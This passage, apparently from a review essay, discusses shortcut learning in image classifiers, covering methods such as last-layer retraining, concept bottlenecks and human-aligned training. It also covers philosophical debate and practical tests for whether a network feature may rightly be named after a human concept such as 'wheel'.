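The most common remedy is to give rare combinations, such as water birds on land, more weight. Group DRO does this by training the whole network to reduce the loss on the worst group, which requires a group label for every training image. In Izmailov and colleagues' experiments, it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 68.8 to 90.6 percent. But after last-layer retraining, the ordinary network reached 91.1 percent and the group DRO network 90.0, so group DRO's gain had come mostly from a better last layer rather than better features.

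Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, found that retraining the last layer doesn't help if the new images are as unbalanced as the old ones, contrary to what earlier work had suggested. The earlier gains came from better balance, which researchers can introduce without noticing when they equalise the classes. In a collection of celebrity portraits, for example, blond men make up 1 percent of the images and all blond people 15 percent. Giving blond and non-blond people equal weight raises the share of blond men to 3.3 percent (half of 1/15) without using gender labels.

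Better worst-group accuracy doesn't guarantee that a network has stopped using the shortcut. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested the method on photographs of skin lesions. Coloured patches appeared only next to benign lesions, so they pasted patches into photographs of cancers. The table gives accuracy in percent.

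| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3 | 77.7 |
| Benign, real patch | 100 | 95.8 |
| Cancer, no patch | 64.4 | 85.8 |
| Cancer, pasted patch | 65.0 | 98.6 |

Retraining helped the network detect many more cancers, but it also produced more false alarms. Maps of the network's activations suggested that it still responded to patches, and Le and colleagues found units that responded to the lesion when it was alone but to the patch when there was one. A new last layer can't separate two cues that share a unit. In the last row, patches made cancers easier to recognise, which is suspicious because they should have made cancers harder to recognise if the network still treated a patch as a sign of a benign lesion. Perhaps retraining introduced a new shortcut. The balanced images had pasted patches only on cancers, so the new layer may have learned to distinguish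 pasted patches from real ones.

### Masking and distorting the training images

Removing the background from the training images helped surprisingly little on Waterbirds. When tested on images with scenery, the network trained only on birds on grey reached 75.2 percent accuracy on the worst group, compared with 73.8 percent for the network trained on the usual images. A network can't learn to ignore scenery if its training images contain none. Xiao and colleagues used random backgrounds, which are better suited to this because they include scenery that doesn't help with prediction.

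Blanking out random blocks of the training images worsened the features that networks learned from Waterbirds. Izmailov and colleagues suspect that a block is more likely to cover the whole bird than the whole background, which would encourage the network to use the background.

Other changes to training make texture a less reliable cue. *Origins and Prevalence* traces part of the preference for texture to the routine practice of training on small random crops, which often cut through an object's outline. Larger crops, distorted colours, blur, noise and longer training together raised a ResNet-50's share of shape choices from 19.5 to 62.2 percent. Its accuracy fell from 76.6 to 71.1 percent on ImageNet but rose from 22.4 to 30.5 percent on sketches.

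### Training on where people look

Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, trained networks on human judgements about which parts of an image matter. The judgements came mostly from an online game in which a player uncovered the regions that seemed most useful for recognising an object, and a neural network tried to name the object from those regions. People mainly chose parts of the face for animals, and for tools they chose the working parts, such as the blade of a shovel.

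The training method, called the neural harmonizer, adds a term to the loss:

1. Calculate how strongly each pixel affects the network's score, which gives a saliency map.
2. Put this map and the human map on a common scale and keep only the above-average regions.
3. Compare the two at several levels of blur.
4. Add the difference, multiplied by a chosen weight, to the usual cross-entropy.

Four networks trained in this way matched the human maps better than ordinary versions did, and were also more accurate. This is encouraging, since the previous methods often reduced accuracy when they got networks to use the preferred cue. But a map shows where a network is sensitive, not what it detects there, so a network that recognised dogs by the texture of their facial fur could match the human map very well.

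### Training on what people find similar

In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) adjusted a large vision model to imitate people's answers when asked to pick the odd one out of three pictures. They then used the model to generate answers for a huge number of ImageNet triplets and fine-tuned other models on those answers.

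Before the fine-tuning, one standard vision transformer placed lizards near plants and fruit with similar colours, textures or backgrounds, but afterwards it placed them near other animals. On triplets from broadly different categories, the fine-tuned models agreed with the majority of people 66 to 69 percent of the time, more often than individual people agreed with one another (62 percent). The models also did up to 9.5 percentage points better on deliberately difficult photographs.

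This training changes which pictures a model treats as alike, but it doesn't specify why they should be alike. A model could therefore learn to treat lizards and dogs as more alike without learning a feature for legs.

### Supervising parts, and concept bottleneck models

Prototypical-part networks learn parts without part labels. They classify an image by comparing its patches with patches stored from training and adding up the similarities. Carloni applied one to breast masses in X-rays and found that its explanations were in line with a radiologist's view. However, the network is trained only on class labels, so the patches it selects may not be parts that people would name.

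Direct supervision means labelling the parts in the training images and penalising the network for getting them wrong. The concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues described in 2020, builds this into the design. Its first half, *g*, turns an image *x* into scores for named concepts, such as "striped wing" and "yellow beak", and its second half, *f*, predicts the label from those scores alone:

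*ĉ* = *g*(*x*), then *ŷ* = *f*(*ĉ*).

A user can correct a wrong concept score and see how the label changes, so the scores affect the label by design. But they may not measure the concepts they are named after.

One problem is leakage, where a concept's score carries information about the label beyond whether the concept is present. Suppose the score for "has wheels" is about 0.90 for cars and 0.98 for lorries. Both scores are correct, but *f* can separate cars from lorries with a cut-off of 0.94. Training the two halves together encourages this, because any difference that helps predict the label lowers the loss. Rounding every score to 0 or 1 would prevent this form of leakage, but would also discard uncertainty about a half-hidden wheel. One warning sign is that the model predicts the label better from its own scores than any classifier could from the true concept labels.

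The other problem is that *g* may predict a concept from the wrong part of the image. If every bird of a species has the same concept labels, *g* can recognise the species from its tail and predict "yellow beak" without using the beak. The artificial images described in *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models* (2024) allow a milder version of this. Each contains two shapes, and a concept such as "thick outline" applies to both, so a network could predict it correctly from either one. Accuracy on the concept labels can't reveal the problem, but recolouring only the beak and checking whether *g*'s prediction changes could.

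### Are larger and more accurate models closer to people?

In certain tests, some large models are closer to people than older classifiers are. CLIP nearly matched people when Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time. In Muttenthaler and colleagues' test with broadly different categories, the self-supervised model DINOv2 agreed with people 57.4 percent of the time before fine-tuning. A vision transformer trained on class labels agreed 36.1 percent of the time, barely above the 33.3 percent expected from guessing. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also process language, did about as well as the better vision models without fine-tuning, or slightly better, but clearly worse than the fine-tuned models. Neither is a current Google model, so newer ones may have closed the gap.

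DINOv2's advantage probably doesn't come only from learning without labels. In *Origins and Prevalence*, a self-supervised ResNet-50 chose shape 37.0 percent of the time, compared with 21.9 percent for a ResNet-50 trained with labels. The network trained with labels reached 40.4 percent when its training images were distorted in the same way as the self-supervised network's.

The effect of accuracy depends on what one measures.

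| What researchers compared | Models | As accuracy rose |
|---|---|---|
| Regions the network and people rely on (Fel and colleagues) | 84 networks | agreement fell among the more accurate networks |
| Share of shape choices (*Origins and Prevalence*) | 16 ImageNet networks | it rose |
| Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds after last-layer retraining (Izmailov and colleagues) | 78 networks | it rose |

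The first row is the most cited evidence that better networks are becoming less human-like, and *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) repeats it. But the networks' agreement with people was never high. The network that agreed most, a DenseNet121, reached 38 percent of the agreement between people, and ConvNeXt, the most accurate, reached 22 percent. Fel and colleagues also tried a control that used the average of all the human maps for every image, and only half of the networks beat it. The saliency maps also weaken the evidence, because a change in how noisy they are could look like a change in strategy.

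ConvNeXt also appears in the third row, where a version pretrained on more images reached 97.2 percent, one of the best results on Waterbirds. Its features separated waterbirds from landbirds extremely well, but on ImageNet, the pixels that most affected a ConvNeXt's scores were often not the ones people chose.

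## When may a learned feature be called by the name of a human concept?

A ConvNeXt's features can separate water birds from land birds almost perfectly, but it is a further claim that one of those features detects webbed feet. Someone might support that claim by pointing out that the network classifies well, or that a picture which strongly activates a unit looks like a foot. The findings on shortcuts count against both kinds of support:

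1. Several decision rules give the right labels for the same training images.
2. Rules that also agree on new images from the same source get the same score on a same-distribution test, so the score can't show which of them a network uses.
3. Networks sometimes use rules that people don't.
4. A picture that looks like an object part fits several descriptions of the unit it activates, and it leaves open whether the unit affects the label.
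5. Therefore, neither high accuracy nor such a picture shows that a network has learned the part.

### Are the premises true?

The fact that several rules fit the same labels is, by itself, a weak reason to doubt that a network has learned the human concept. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, compares the problem to the philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about "grue", a word for anything that is green before a certain future date or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far fits "emeralds are grue" as well as "emeralds are green", yet nobody expects emeralds to turn blue. A rival rule therefore deserves attention only if training might find it. The philosopher W. V. Quine suggested that people can trust their preference for "green" because evolution shaped their sense of similarity. A network has no such history, so Quine's answer gives no assurance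 about which rule it will learn.

Accuracy helps to distinguish between the rules a network might be using, because real cues rarely agree on every image. Suppose half the test photographs show cars, and roads appear in 90 percent of the car photographs and 20 percent of the others. Going by the road alone would be right 85 percent of the time, so a network that scores 97 percent cannot be relying on the road alone. But high accuracy does not rule out a combination of weak cues, such as the road, glossy paint and number plates. BagNets, for example, classify images fairly accurately by summing evidence from small patches.

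Rival rules are a practical concern because classifiers sometimes use them. The Fisher vector model relied on a copyright tag, and Ilyas and colleagues found that networks can learn from patterns too faint for people to see. Many of the clearest demonstrations used planted cues, though, so they show that networks can use rival rules but not how often this happens.

Buckner describes an experiment by Zhou and Firestone in which participants looked at adversarial images and guessed which label a computer would give. They were right far more often than chance. Zhou and Firestone suggest that networks judge what a thing looks like much as people do, but never learned to distinguish what it looks like from what it is. Boge (2024) objects in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* that these images are a selected subset, and that other adversarial images fit human judgement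 far less well. The argument holds either way, because it requires only that networks sometimes use rules people don't.

A wheel-like picture generated from a learned feature is some evidence that the feature detects wheels. Suppose a wheel detector would produce such a picture 90 percent of the time, and a dark-ring detector would do so 60 percent of the time. If the two were equally likely beforehand, the picture raises the probability of a wheel detector only from 50 to 60 percent.

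Accuracy and pictures are not enough to show that a learned feature matches a human concept, but networks may still have part detectors. High accuracy is equally poor evidence that a network relies on texture. Other evidence, such as the effect of deleting the wheel unit in AlexNet, can support naming a feature after a human concept.

### What counts as having a concept

Philosophers who have reviewed this evidence disagree partly because they set different standards. Freiesleben counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate about it, and treats learning a concept as a matter of degree. For example, a child who can add positive numbers but not negative ones has partly learned addition. By this standard, networks learn some human concepts and some non-human ones.

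Freiesleben adds that networks often fail to learn how important each feature should be. Even if a network detects gibbon-like fur in an altered picture of a panda, it should give more weight to the panda's shape. This fits the Waterbirds results, where a network could recognise the bird but gave the background more weight.

Freiesleben challenges researchers to show a network whose individual units meet both conditions, coactivation and functional role. The bed and wheel units come close to meeting this challenge for two concepts. They support the claim that some units represent concepts, but not the much stronger claim that networks generally store concepts in individual units.

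Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, is cautious about the evidence for concepts in single units, and notes that networks also spread concepts over many units and even several layers. Freiesleben describes Räz as finding that evidence compelling, which is stronger than Räz's own position. Räz does accept that networks learn relations between concepts. For example, a network that learned to recognise hangars and airfields seems to have learned about aeroplanes in the process. Räz counts such relations as part of a concept's meaning, in addition to the things the concept applies to.

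Räz considers the methods unreliable for identifying which concept a network has learned. Network dissection can only return names from its list of labelled concepts, and even the best match may be wrong. People who look at the image regions themselves are not limited to the list, but the regions can still be ambiguous. For example, a person may see an aeroplane when the network is responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars.

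Räz proposes combining methods with different weaknesses, such as activation maximisation and TCAV. If both indicate that a feature represents "aeroplane", the name is more credible. But both examine the same network, and if nearly every aeroplane in its training photographs was a shiny tube, both may support the name "aeroplane" for a feature that detects shiny tubes. His other remedy, artificial images with labelled parts, is better for this problem because the designer can include matt aeroplanes and shiny tubes that are not aeroplanes.

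A feature may also have no exact name. Räz illustrates this with an analogy to colour words. A language with few colour terms draws all the boundaries in different places from a richer language, rather than simply lacking some of its terms. Similarly, a classifier that only has to separate cars from boats might have one feature that covers wheels, wheel arches and bumpers. Researchers have few methods for studying a network's concepts as a whole.

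### Stand-ins and artefacts

Boge sets a higher standard. A concept must be stable, open to revision and meaningfully connected to other concepts, and Boge doubts that networks have such concepts. Instead, they develop functional concept proxies, which have the same effects as a concept would in every task in a certain set, but different effects in at least one task outside it.

One of Boge's examples is an image generator studied by Bau and colleagues. Deleting the units associated with trees made it draw fewer trees, so those units functioned as the concept "tree". Other units produced grey-violet smudges. Boge argues that no person would learn to connect a bed with a smudge, and concludes that the network had learned correlations between pixels instead of what a bed is. The inference seems weak, because the researchers could improve the pictures by deleting the smudge units. A faulty unit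 elsewhere in the network doesn't show that the tree units respond to anything other than trees.

The definition of a proxy is also very permissive. Boge accepts that an automatic door with an electric eye presumably has a proxy for "person", although its designers built it in, whereas networks develop theirs during training. But the idea is useful for naming features because it replaces a yes-or-no question with the question of which cases a feature can stand in for a concept in. A feature might stand in for "wheel" on cars seen from the side but not on trains.

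Buckner asks whether features that people can't perceive are real patterns in the data or artefacts, which are patterns produced by how an instrument processes its input. A lens flare in a photograph is an artefact because it reliably indicates where the sun was but wasn't itself part of the scene. Bird plumage, however, can have real colour contrasts that most people can't see. Many animals can see them because they have four kinds of colour receptor.

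In the published version, Buckner adds that the same pattern can be useful for one purpose and harmful for another. For example, when a sum of waves is used to approximate a signal, the approximation overshoots at sudden jumps. In a heart recording, the overshoot could help locate the phases of a beat, but someone who used its height to calibrate a pacemaker could make a serious mistake.

Buckner suggests two ways to detect artefacts:

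- **Triangulation:** train networks with different designs and settings on the same data. A feature that appears in all of them is less likely to be an artefact of one design.
- **Intervention:** change the feature and see whether anything else changes. While living in Germany, Buckner used to get a visual migraine when cycling through a certain forest on sunny days. The migraine was a perfect sign of the forest, but treating it would have changed nothing about the trees.

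Triangulation across networks can't reveal that a cue is spurious, because a hospital's tag really is in its X-rays and every network trained on them might learn it. Intervening on the world is more informative, since adding the same tag to another patient's X-ray wouldn't change whether that patient has pneumonia.

Boge and Buckner disagree about whether a network with inscrutable features might have concepts alien to people. Boge thinks not, and compares the network to a police officer who fails to recognise a fugitive wearing a little make-up. Most people would doubt the officer's competence before crediting him with alien concepts. However, Boge agrees that such features may be useful. A network may succeed because of a feature that still works under new conditions but for which nobody has a concept, and Boge calls this the Actually Smart Hans Problem.

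Boge's example of this difficulty is SciNet, a network that predicted the motion of a simulated pendulum using three internal units. One tracked the damping, another the spring constant, and the third was barely active. The researchers could name the first two easily because they already knew which quantities to plot them against. If a unit had tracked a quantity that no one had thought of, even the closest existing name would have been wrong.

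### Features that work on new tasks

Freiesleben's main evidence that networks learn general features comes from transfer learning, in which researchers adapt, or fine-tune, a network trained on one task to perform another. This often works well with few new images. At least some of the network's features must therefore capture patterns that hold beyond the first set of photographs, because otherwise none would help with the second.

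This is a good argument against the view that networks learn only spurious cues, but it doesn't show that the useful features are ones people have names for. Kataoka, Okayasu and colleagues (2021), in *Pre-training without Natural Images*, trained networks on fractals, which contain no objects at all. They generated each category as follows:

1. Choose between two and eight random transformations, each of which can rotate, stretch and shift a point.
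2. Start with a point, apply one of the transformations at random and draw a dot where the point lands.
3. Repeat this many thousands of times to produce an image.
4. Vary the numbers slightly to get more images of the same category.

They then fine-tuned the networks on ordinary photographs. In one set-up, a ResNet-50 reached 92.1 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10. Increasing the number of fractal categories from 16 to 1,000 raised accuracy by 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 and by 16.0 points on a version with 100 classes, so the network benefited from the fractals. In some but not all comparisons, fractals worked better than photographs from ImageNet or Places, a collection of scenes.

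A network can thus learn useful features without having seen a wheel or an ear. It may have learned such parts during fine-tuning, so the result doesn't show that the finished classifier lacks them. But if pretraining on fractals can prepare a network for photographs, successful transfer from ImageNet is not evidence that the network learned object parts from ImageNet.

Networks can also keep relying on spurious cues after they are fine-tuned for a new task. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, fine-tuned ImageNet networks on CIFAR-10, which has no class for tennis balls or chain-link fences. When they pasted a yellow circle or a chain pattern onto the test photographs, the networks' answers shifted towards particular classes. The answers of networks trained only on CIFAR-10 barely changed. In another experiment, the pretraining photographs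 showed people with dogs but never with cats. The presence of a person still affected the network's choice between dog and cat after fine-tuning on photographs without people.

A simple model shows why a cue can survive fine-tuning. Suppose a score equals 2*a* + 3*b*, where *b* measures yellow circles and is zero in every new training image. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its input, so the weight on *b* stays at 3 however long the fine-tuning lasts. In deep networks, however, Salman and colleagues found that cues carried over less strongly when they retrained all the layers instead of only the last one. When they spread a planted yellow square evenly across the new classes, retraining all the layers removed the network's dependence on it, but retraining only the last layer did not remove it completely.

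In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) confirm that fine-tuned models can inherit biases, but find that fairly small changes to the fine-tuning data can correct them, often with almost no loss in performance. This helps most when someone knows which cue to correct. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still treats inherited bias as the usual outcome and encourages more work on removing it before fine-tuning.

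None of this refutes Freiesleben's claim that some features must be general. But the success of a transferred network doesn't show that each of its features is general, because the yellow-circle cue can transfer with the rest of the network without contributing to the new task.

### Testing the name "wheel"

Suppose a researcher finds a feature, a single unit or a direction in a layer, that is most active on car wheels. "Wheel" is the obvious name, but "ring", "tyre rubber" and "car above a road" would also fit the same photographs. The table shows how the feature should behave if each name is correct.

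| Test picture | "Wheel" | "Ring" | "Tyre rubber" | "Car above a road" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car parked on a street | active | active | active | active |
| Wooden cart wheel against a barn | active | active | silent | silent |
| Lifebuoy | silent | active | silent | silent |
| Flat strip of tyre tread | silent | silent | active | silent |
| Car body on blocks above a road | silent | silent | silent | active |

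The street photograph is typical of the images that researchers use to name features, but it can't distinguish between any of the four names. The cart wheel excludes two of them, and the lifebuoy is needed to exclude "ring". Unfamiliar objects matter here for the same reason as in tests on animals. Boge recounts how the psychologist Irene Pepperberg asked a parrot named Alex in what way two objects were the same or different. The objects and colours were new to the test, because a correct answer about familiar ones might have been a habit.

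Real features rarely behave as neatly as the table suggests. Suppose a feature is active on 90 percent of image patches that show a wheel and on 2 percent of all other patches. If wheels appear in only 1 percent of patches, then out of 10,000 patches the feature is active on 90 with a wheel and 198 without one, so only 31 percent of the patches that activate it show a wheel. It is correct to say that the feature responds to wheels, but wrong to assume that there is a wheel wherever it is active.

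The researcher must also test whether the classifier uses the feature as evidence of wheels. If so, removing the feature should lower the scores of cars, buses and bicycles, and leave those of boats and horses largely unchanged. Photographs of cars cropped to exclude the wheels provide a further control. If removing the feature lowers the car score just as much in these photographs, its effect on the score can't depend on visible wheels.

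Even a feature that passed all of these tests would be a wheel detector only in a limited sense. A person also knows that wheels turn and carry weight, which a classifier may not need to represent to label still photographs. Freiesleben's standard would justify the name, but Boge would still call the feature a proxy. The disagreement matters little to someone who only wants to predict the classifier's mistakes, as long as the name is reported with the range of objects and views on which the feature passed the tests.

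Existing studies usually carry out only some of these tests. *Zoom In* left out the removal test for its car unit, and Klotz and colleagues tested the names of their bird features but not the features' effect on a classifier. Zhou and colleagues did remove a wheel unit, but the damage they found would be just as consistent with the name "tyre rubber". Studies probably most often omit pictures chosen to separate rival names, although these often take less work to make than a new interpretability method.

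### What a wrong name hides from an auditor

An auditor who examines a classifier through its labelled features relies on the labels being right in every setting. Schwalbe (2022) writes in *Concept Embedding Analysis* that assessing vision networks in practice requires a "globally valid association" between human concepts and the model's internals. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023) point out in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* that current methods often simplify this association to one direction per concept, for concepts such as "car". Freiesleben warns that some tools already give users explanations that assume single units represent concepts.

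Suppose a feature labeled "wheel" actually responds to dark rings on asphalt. An auditor tests it on 1,000 photographs of cars with visible wheels, 960 on asphalt and 40 on snow. The feature is active in 950 of the asphalt photographs and 4 of the snow photographs. The overall rate of 95.4 percent makes the name look safe, even though the rate on snow is only 10 percent. The name also leads the auditor to choose the wrong follow-up tests. Someone who believes the feature detects wheels will check cars with covered wheels and may never think to check cars on snow.

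A harmless name can also hide a discriminatory cue. TCAV found that the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron". If a feature that responds to women were labelled "apron strings", an auditor looking for gender bias would have no reason to examine it. Deleting a wrongly named feature is risky too, because a feature labelled "background" may also carry information about the object.

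In a fine-tuned classifier, the problem may not show up in the auditor's images. Nobody could have discovered the yellow-circle cue from ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, so the auditor should also ask what data the original network was trained on.

A list of correctly named features can be misleading if the classifier relies mostly on unnamed ones. An auditor can check this by suppressing every feature whose name has passed the tests and measuring the accuracy that remains. If a car classifier still recognises 90 percent of cars without its wheel, window and headlight features, the auditor learns little from those names about which features it requires. The classifier may have backups for the suppressed features, or it may have relied on other features all along.
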